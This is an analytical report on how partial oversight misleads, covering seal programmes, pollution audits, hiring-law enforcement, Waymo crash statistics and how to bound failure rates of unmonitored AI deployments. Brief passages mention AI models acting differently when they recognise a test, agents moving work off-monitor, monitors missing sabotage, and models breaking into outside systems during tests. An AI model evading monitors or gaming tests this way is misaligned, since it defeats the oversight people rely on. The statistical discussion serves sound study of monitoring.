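| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for the sites' popularity and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

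A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Here, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves and had reportedly withdrawn only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

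TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that all the others had to make changes first. Those figures describe TRUSTe's procedure, not how the certified sites behaved. A better defence would have been that the seal covered privacy, whereas SiteAdvisor mostly measured junk mail and unwanted software. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. But Edelman argues that users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general, in which case it misled them even if it was accurate about privacy.

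In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's trade association started in 1989. Disasters such as the one at Bhopal, India, had damaged the whole industry's reputation. The association required its members to adopt the programme's rules, but they assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

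King and Lenox had emissions data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Plants had to report these emissions to the US government whether or not their owners were members. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then calculated how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and type of production.

Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members of the programme, as were larger firms, firms with well-known names and firms in dirtier parts of the industry. In some of the analyses, members then improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, so the safer conclusion is that the programme didn't noticeably speed up improvement.

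Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Anyone with data only on members could easily have credited Responsible Care with a fall that was happening anyway.

One weakness is that members may simply have reported their emissions more accurately than careless or dishonest firms, which would make them look dirtier. The programme also changed later. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful programmes of this kind often use third parties to check that members comply.

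### When the volunteers are better

BBBOnLine, TRUSTe's competitor, examined applicants in more detail, and only three of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy. This is weak evidence, because the difference from other sites was not statistically significant, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms the estimate in Edelman's table is in the opposite direction. The stricter process was also slow. When Edelman was writing, BBBOnLine reported that it had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

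Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, offered a wellness programme to a random selection of employees at the University of Illinois. The employees who took up the offer already had lower medical spending and healthier habits in the previous year, so comparing them with everyone else would have made the programme look effective. The researchers instead compared everyone who had received the offer with everyone who hadn't, and found no significant effect on medical spending.

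Whether safe or unsafe firms volunteer for scrutiny depends partly on each one's cost of passing. Suppose a safety certificate brings in $100,000 of business. If the examiners are thorough, a safe firm might spend $20,000 on the process and an unsafe one $300,000 on repairs, so only the safe firm applies. If the examiners accept a signed form, both firms can pass for $20,000. The unsafe firm may then be keener to apply, because it has more suspicion to dispel.

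By this reasoning, a developer that lets outsiders read its raw transcripts gives better evidence of good conduct than one that signs a statement of principles, because a developer with something to hide would risk much more by sharing transcripts than by signing. But a firm's prominence matters too, as it did in the chemical industry. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with embedded evaluators, are among the best-known AI developers and may have faced the most pressure to accept them.

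Nobody seems to have done a comparison like Edelman's for AI developers. It would require a measure of safety that covers both the companies that accept scrutiny and those that refuse it.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Even compulsory audits can depend on volunteering if companies decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Since July 2023, New York City has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page.

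The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often different groups advance. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law doesn't require any particular ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices to candidates at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

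The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have put the report where nobody could find it. Others may have decided that their tool is outside the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes the co-founder of an auditing firm, who said many employers argue that their tool doesn't fully replace human judgement. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

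Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for a violation, but a published audit that shows a low ratio could help a rejected candidate win a much larger discrimination case. In the reports that the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This could be because the software is fair, or because the software is biased and employers published only the audits that went well.

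In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but not all such software falls under the law, so that figure can't be used as the share of companies the law covers. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers could verify its data.

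Many of the published audits also lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84, but none of another 40 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women, the tool advanced 42 of 140 women, and the true ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, and that more tools could fall below 0.8 once missing data were taken into account.

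The first of those two findings is uncertain because the paper's abstract states it in a confusing double negative. The abstract may mean the opposite, that most audits reported no ratio below 0.8. The point about missing data holds either way.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

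Both reviews had the same coverage, so the gap in their findings comes from detection. The city hasn't confirmed the 17 problems, but if all of them are real and include the one it found, its detection rate was at most about 6%. DLA Piper reports that city staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Coverage was a separate failure. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers already known to have published audits, which left out any employer that had published nothing. The city otherwise relied mostly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

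The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Its enforcement may still become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions.

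### Who signed the EU code of practice?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the law behind it also applies to companies that don't sign. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show they comply with the law by following the code, which reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

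Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. The European Commission now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, down from 28 on an earlier list. Eight names, mostly little-known firms, no longer appear and one has been added, but the page does not explain the changes.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and, according to TechInformed, criticised the rest for "overreach". TechInformed also noted that the original list of signatories included no Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the current list.

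A signature is weak evidence of safety. The chapter on safety and security matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so many of the smaller signatories gave up little by accepting it. The break-ins of 2026 involved models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which signed, and from Meta, which didn't, so they don't separate signatories from non-signatories either. If regulators scrutinise signatories less, they will also learn less about whether those companies deserve the lighter scrutiny.

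### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

New York employers hire their own auditors, and OpenAI selected its outside assessors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much such arrangements can matter. Industrial plants there had to submit pollution audits, but they chose and paid the auditors.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the existing audit system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

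Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

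The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements. An AI regulator that copied only one of them might get much less benefit. Pollution is also easier to measure a second time than an AI model's tendency to deceive.

This was a failure of detection. Coverage was complete, because the auditors visited every plant and the government received a report on each one. But in the separate experiment on inspectors' discretion, the set of plants the regulator visited changed.

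### Cleaner air on monitored days

Even an honest examiner can get a misleading result if people know when the examination will happen. Many US air monitors take readings only once every six days, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare the air near these monitors on days when they were on with days when they were off.

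Pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. Because monitoring follows a six-day cycle, monitored days fall on every day of the week, so lighter weekend traffic can't explain the difference. The gap was larger when a city was at risk of exceeding federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped reduce pollution on those days.

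An average gap of 1.6% is small, and the monitors' readings would still be good enough for most purposes. But the gap could matter for a city just above the legal limit, where the incentive to reduce pollution temporarily is strongest.

Officials can also stop measuring when they expect bad results. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether local governments' monitors went offline more often on days when those governments had forecast high pollution. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer readings on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, the researchers found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

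The readings are missing not at random, like those from the scale that fails under heavy parcels, though the pattern doesn't prove that anyone switched off a particular monitor on purpose. The researchers could detect this only because they had forecasts for the days without readings. An AI overseer with an independent record of when a company ran its riskiest tests could similarly check whether the company's logs have more gaps during those tests.

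Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to pollute less during official emissions tests. The software recognised a test from clues such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Regulators could have tested all of those cars in a laboratory without finding the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

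### Bank deposits that moved

People may also respond to oversight by moving somewhere without it. In 2009, the G20 group of large economies pressed tax havens to sign treaties requiring them to share bank information with other governments on request. The havens signed more than 300 that year.

In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) used data on the deposits that residents of each country held in each tax haven. After a haven signed a treaty with a country, that country's residents reduced their deposits there by about 11%. But deposits rose in havens that had no treaty with the depositors' country, and the total held in tax havens stayed roughly the same, so most of the money remained offshore.

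Suppose residents of one country have $1 billion in a tax haven with a treaty and $1 billion in one without. If $110 million moves from the first to the second, their tax authority, which receives data only from the first, will see an 11% fall in offshore deposits, although the total hasn't changed. The share of the money it can see has dropped from 50% to 44.5%.

The same result also shows that displacement was limited, as nearly nine tenths of the deposits stayed where they were. Some owners may have had nothing to hide, and others may have thought the treaties too weak to threaten them, since a government had to ask about a particular person before it received any information. The data recorded only the immediate owner of an account, so they could miss people who hid behind shell companies.

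### Does AI misuse move to open-weight models?

People who want to misuse AI can avoid monitored services by running an open-weight model privately, as the University of Toronto researchers did with their computer worm. Their demonstration shows that this is possible, but not how many people switch to private models because of monitoring.

Some kinds of misuse seem to be concentrated on openly available models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, reported in 2023 that offenders were using openly available image generators on their own computers. This is good evidence of where that misuse happens, but weaker evidence that monitoring drove offenders to these models, because many of them may never have used a monitored service.

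Other criminals have continued to use monitored services. WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals sold in 2023, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open model. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks found newer versions running on Mixtral, which is open-weight, and on Grok, which the sellers accessed through xAI's own service.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. A group with those resources could surely have run an open-weight model, so it probably thought Claude's abilities were worth the risk of detection. As open-weight models improve, attackers have less reason to accept that risk. Providers also find such cases through their own monitoring, which can't detect attackers who have stopped using their models.

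No public study seems to follow users after a provider bans them or tightens its safeguards. Some misuse probably moves elsewhere, but how much is unknown. If a provider makes its filters stricter and then detects half as much misuse, some of the people responsible may have given up, some may have learned to disguise their requests, and others may be running a model at home. The provider can't tell from its logs who gave up and who is running a model at home.

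## How far can findings about observed systems be extended to the rest?

A common argument for the safety of AI systems goes like this: "We monitored these systems and saw no serious failure, so such systems are safe." The conclusion depends on four premises:

- The monitoring would have detected a serious failure.
- The systems that nobody monitored resemble the monitored ones.
- People will use the systems in future much as they have so far.
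- The company monitored enough systems to reveal a rare failure.

A company can have excellent evidence for one of these and none for another.

### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI said in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents and had detected no sabotage. The remaining traffic came mostly from custom or local setups.

With coverage this high, differences between monitored and unmonitored traffic matter less than usual. Sabotage would have to be 999 times as common in the unmonitored traffic for half of it to occur there. That seems unlikely, but sabotage could still be more common there, because engineers who build their own setups may leave out the usual restrictions, and an agent trying to avoid the monitor could move its work to a local machine. If the agents ran a million sessions, about 1,000 would go unmonitored, and a single act of sabotage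 could do serious damage.

The premise that monitors detect sabotage is the weaker one. A monitor that catches one act of sabotage in ten has about a 5% chance of missing all of 28 acts, so finding none doesn't rule out a couple of dozen. Reading everything doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. The Anthropic monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulation flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Detection-controlled estimation couldn't correct for sabotage that no monitor recognises, and it has the same limit with tax evasion.

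The March statement also covered only coding agents. Four months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while taking a security test. The break-in doesn't prove the statement wrong, but anyone who had treated the statement as evidence about all of OpenAI's internal agents would have been misled.

### What can 1,000 clean deployments show?

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 deployments of an AI system for a year and sees no serious failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have happened yet. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

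Let p be the chance that a deployment fails during the year, and n the number of deployments. If deployments fail independently, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

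If 1,000 deployments produce no serious failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Whether that is good enough depends on how widely the system is used and how much harm a failure would cause. A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 serious failures in a million deployments. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million deployments without a failure.

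If the monitor detects only a fraction d of failures, the limit rises to 3/(nd), which is 0.6% if the monitor detects half of all failures and 3% if it detects a tenth.

Independence is often doubtful too, because deployments of the same model share its weaknesses. Suppose the 1,000 deployments belong to 20 customers with 50 each, and whether a deployment fails depends entirely on how the customer set it up. The company has then observed the equivalent of 20 independent cases, and the upper limit is about 14%.

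### What if the other deployments are different?

Now suppose the 1,000 monitored deployments are 60% of the total. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds for this kind of problem that assume nothing about the missing cases. At best, none of the unmonitored deployments fails. At worst, all of them do, and the overall rate could be as high as

0.6 × 0.3% + 0.4 × 100% ≈ 40.2%

More data from the monitored 60% of deployments would barely lower the upper bound on the overall failure rate. Even if the company knew for certain that those deployments never fail, the bound would still be 40%, because the unmonitored deployments could all fail.

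Manski's bounds hold whatever happens in the unseen cases, provided that detection is good and the coverage figure is correct. Their main weakness is that they are often too wide to guide a decision. The upper bound, for example, assumes that every unmonitored deployment fails, which few people would believe.

Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming a limit on how different the unmonitored deployments are, then varying that limit.

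| Highest failure rate assumed for unmonitored deployments | Upper bound for all deployments |
|---|---|
| 0.3%, the same as the limit for monitored ones | 0.3% |
| 0.9%, three times that limit | 0.5% |
| 3%, ten times | 1.4% |
| 30%, a hundred times | 12.2% |
| 100%, no assumption | 40.2% |

The company can't tell from the data which row to use. Ten times may not be a cautious assumption, since in the IRS figures the under-reporting rate was 1% for wages and 63% for income with little or no outside reporting.

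The company can also work backwards from the overall failure rate it could tolerate. If that rate is 1%, the unmonitored deployments could fail at up to about 2%, which is seven times the limit for the monitored ones. Critics can then focus on whether a sevenfold difference is plausible.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest applying Manski's bounds and Paul Rosenbaum's form of sensitivity analysis to databases of AI incidents. Their main example is the faulty software that cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They infer from this loss and two assumed figures that each deployment had a 98% chance of failure. But people study that deployment because it failed, so it can't show how often such deployments fail. Generalizing from it could lead a reader to overestimate the danger of unseen systems,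 just as easily as a clean record could lead them to underestimate it.

### How many deployments are there?

The 60% figure also needs evidence, because there may be no full list of deployments. Capture–recapture can give an estimate if there is a second list.

Suppose an insurer has its own list of 500 deployments, and 300 of them are among the 1,000 that the company monitors. If the insurer's list is a fair sample of all deployments, the company monitors about 300/500, or 60%, of them. The total is then

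1,000 × 500 / 300 ≈ 1,667

Of these, 1,200 are on at least one list and about 467 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a deployment more or less likely to be on the other. Customers who avoid monitoring may also avoid insurance, in which case the lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. If there were really 3,000 deployments, the company would be monitoring only a third of them, and the upper bound in the "ten times" row would be 2.1% instead of 1.4%.

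The method also misses deployments that could never appear on either list, just as the two fuzzing teams missed flaws that their tools couldn't reach.

### Reweighting

Sometimes the company knows how the monitored deployments differ from the rest. Say it monitors 900 chat assistants, of which one fails, and 100 agents, of which two fail. The failure rate among all 1,000 is 0.3%. If agents make up half of all deployments, though, the company should give the two groups equal weight:

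0.5 × 0.11% + 0.5 × 2% ≈ 1.1%

This assumes that, among both agents and chat assistants, the monitored systems are like the unmonitored ones. In the terms used earlier, the data must be missing at random within each type. The method can't help with a type of system that nobody has monitored. It can also put a lot of weight on very little evidence. With two failures in 100, the true rate for agents could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

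Reweighting can fail, as it did in the COVID-19 vaccination surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined. The largest survey was weighted to match the US population by age and sex, but in May 2021 it still overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. A large US Census Bureau survey overestimated it by 14 points. The people who answered evidently differed from others of the same age and sex in ways that affected whether they got vaccinated.

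### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a model in the 1970s for situations where observed and unobserved cases differ in ways that nobody has recorded. One equation predicts whether a case is observed, another predicts the outcome, and the model allows the unexplained parts of the two to be related.

Suppose a regulator invites AI firms to take part in an audit that scores their safety out of 100. It randomly divides the firms into two groups and offers one group a small payment for taking part and the other a large one. With the small payment, 50% of firms accept, and they score 80 on average. With the large payment, 90% accept, and they score 74 on average.

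The lottery made the two groups alike, so the difference comes from the extra 40% of firms that only the large payment attracted. They must have scored about 66.5 on average. Firms that are more reluctant to take part seem to be less safe, and Heckman's model extends this pattern to the 10% who refused even the large payment. In this simple case, its formula is

average score of participants = average score of all firms + k × λ

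Here k measures how closely safety goes with willingness to take part. The number λ depends on the share of firms that accept, and is about 0.80 when half accept and 0.195 when 90% do. The two averages, 80 and 74, give a k of about 10 and an average of about 72 for all firms.

These figures imply that the 10% of firms that refused even the large payment would score about 55. That number comes from the model's assumption that safety and willingness together follow a bell-shaped distribution, not from data on those firms. If a few firms refused because they were hiding something extremely dangerous, the estimate could be far too optimistic.

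In practice, the model also needs a factor that, like the payment, changes who takes part but has no direct effect on safety. Without a lottery, a researcher might use cloud providers' support for a monitoring tool as that factor. This would fail if careful firms had chosen their provider because it supported the tool.

### How much is a large sample worth?

A company might hope that 1,000 deployments are enough to outweigh some imbalance in how it chose them. Meng's formula for the error of a sample also gives an effective sample size, meaning the size of a random sample that would be about as accurate. With f for coverage and ρ for the correlation between failing and being monitored, it is

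effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

If none of the 1,000 monitored deployments fails but 3% of the other 667 do, the correlation ρ between being monitored and failing is about −0.135. The effective sample size is then about 82.

The company couldn't calculate this from its own records. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out that nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, which contains only observed cases. Bradley and colleagues could calculate it for the vaccination surveys because the US government later published a count of people vaccinated, but there is no such count of AI failures.

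### Does the record still apply after a change?

A clean record describes the systems as they were when they were observed. If only 200 of the 1,000 deployments ran the latest version of the model, that version's record gives an upper limit of 1.5% (3/200) on its failure rate. The company can count the older deployments only if it has reason to think the update didn't make failures more likely. The Good–Turing estimate for undiscovered software behaviours relies on a similar assumption, that the next input comes from the same process as the earlier ones.

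Findings about a model may not hold when its circumstances change, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's models attacked outside organisations after a configuration error left their tests connected to the internet. Thousands of runs without an attack in sealed environments would have been poor evidence of what the models would do with internet access.

### Waymo's crashes and those of human drivers

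Driverless taxis have much better safety data than most AI systems. Waymo, the largest US operator, publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026 without anyone at the wheel. Those miles were driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
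| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Records of human drivers' crashes are less complete than records of Waymo's. Federal rules require Waymo to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag deploys, and the cars' sensors record what happened. But an estimated 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are not reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human rate for injury crashes upward.

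Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The 32% estimate is national and may not fit every city, but the human rate would have to be more than five times too high for the difference to disappear. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo also tries to compare similar driving. It uses human crashes from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and weights each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there. This reweighting matters because busy districts have more crashes per mile. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the figures for human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if its taxis do more night driving than other cars, this omission makes Waymo look worse.

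### An independent check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation. The study covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed Waymo crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human count. To do this, they read the companies' written descriptions of each incident, and they kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents. With the other crashes removed, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

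The result depends on how Teoh and colleagues judged the other 308 incidents. If all of these had been serious enough to report, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4, well above the human rate. That isn't realistic, because many of the incidents were trivial. For Waymo's rate to match the human rate, Teoh and colleagues would have had to misjudge about 139 incidents, or 45%.

Some evidence suggests that they excluded too many incidents. Across all companies, 16% of the incidents they judged too minor to report had some police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's excluded incidents were counted, its rate would be about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate. That test is probably too harsh on Waymo, since many of the crashes they kept had no recorded police involvement.

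Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to judge the same kind of descriptions and found a related problem. The federal data named a police agency in 512 crashes, but the model classed 240 of these as too minor to report, nearly always because the company's description didn't mention the police. A study that relies on companies' descriptions can therefore miss crashes that other fields in the same data would reveal.

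The human benchmark also depends heavily on the area chosen. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is about 1.3. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. Much of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in San Francisco itself. Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human benchmark in both analyses, by 90% in Waymo's and about 76% in Teoh and colleagues'.

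Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this estimate rests on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about a tenth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

### What do critics say?

Many criticisms concern whether Waymo's driving is comparable with human driving. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less (*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, 2026). Leaving freeways out of the human benchmark answers part of this objection. But in Teoh and colleagues' data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Matching by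 location should reduce this mismatch but may not remove it.

Liu also said that independent researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo disputed this, since it publishes its crash and location data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who couldn't think of any obvious crash data that Waymo was withholding. Lee agreed that it would be better if outsiders did more of the analysis. Waymo's critics seem to have a stronger case about its remote staff, who help cars in difficult situations. An outside audit found that Waymo's remote assistance met industry standards, but the full extent of the help isn't public.

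Another criticism is that taxis often drive empty. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that about half of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger, which leaves fewer people in the car to injure. Jang estimated the effect of this for driverless cars generally, using crashes above a set level of severity. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers'. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap with human drivers. This correction isn't exact, because trips with passengers may also differ from empty trips in route, time and speed.

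Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes are down 82%, the same as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, though they probably make the injury figures look somewhat better.

Koopman also argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, because a bad update could suddenly make the cars dangerous. Resetting each time would discard useful evidence if most updates change little. But combining data from every version, as Waymo does, could hide a recent deterioration for a long time. If an update doubled the injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, the overall rate would rise only to about 0.69 after 10 million more miles.

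### Deaths

Waymo's record on injuries doesn't show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the national rate. In 2016, when no driverless fleet had come close to that distance, the RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock concluded that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

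Waymo's cars have now driven more than 240 million miles. According to Zipper, they had been in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, and Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Two crashes in that distance are consistent with a true rate anywhere between one per 18 million miles and one per 520 million. The observed rate of one per 64 million miles is higher than the average for human drivers, but it is too uncertain to show that Waymo's true rate is higher.

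The comparison is also unfair to Waymo. When two human drivers collide and one dies, the national figure counts one death against the miles driven by both cars. If one of the cars is a Waymo, the calculation counts the death against Waymo's miles alone.

Waymo acknowledges that its cars haven't driven enough miles to support a statistical conclusion about deaths. Koopman has estimated that this would take about 2 billion miles, though in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* he puts it at 1 billion.

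### Other places and other companies

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on ordinary streets in the areas where they have driven most. The evidence is much weaker for conditions they have rarely encountered. Koopman told The New Republic that most of the data come from places with relatively good driving conditions, and that the cars have little experience of snowstorms or hurricanes. The magazine also reports that Waymo temporarily suspended its service in San Antonio after floodwater swept one of its cars away.

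Waymo's record is also poor evidence about other companies. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because its competitors publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires them to. One competitor, Cruise, stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's higher share could reflect fewer minor crashes, so outsiders can't tell without its mileage whether it crashed more often per mile.

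Jang tried to include every company by comparing types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. But a company's cars could have a small share of single-vehicle crashes and still crash more often overall than human drivers do.

Even this approach produces data mostly about Waymo. When Jang defined driverless crashes as those for which the company had listed no operator, 455 of the 456 were Waymo's. Cruise had listed its driverless cars as having a remote operator, so the definition left them out. Including crashes with remote operators raised the total to 576, of which 79% were still Waymo's.

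## How could oversight be arranged so that what it sees represents the rest?

Most AI developers publish nothing like Waymo's crash and mileage data, and statistical corrections can't replace data that nobody collected. Overseers can instead change how they collect data by making their lists more complete, choosing some cases at random, examining cases more thoroughly and making it safer for people to report problems. Each of these changes fixes only one weakness.

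### Iraq's declared and undeclared nuclear work

Random sampling covers only the cases on the list, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq. Under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, Iraq declared its nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. In the 1980s they regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover.

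The earlier inspectors seem to have been right about the declared fuel. The mistake was to work from a list that Iraq had written, though this may not have been the inspectors' fault. They could in theory request a special inspection of undeclared places, but they had little information to justify one.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing agreements. Countries that accept it declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places that hold no declared nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA compares the results with satellite images, trade data and other information. If one country reports selling centrifuge parts to another that has declared no use for them, the IAEA has reason to ask about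 the sale.

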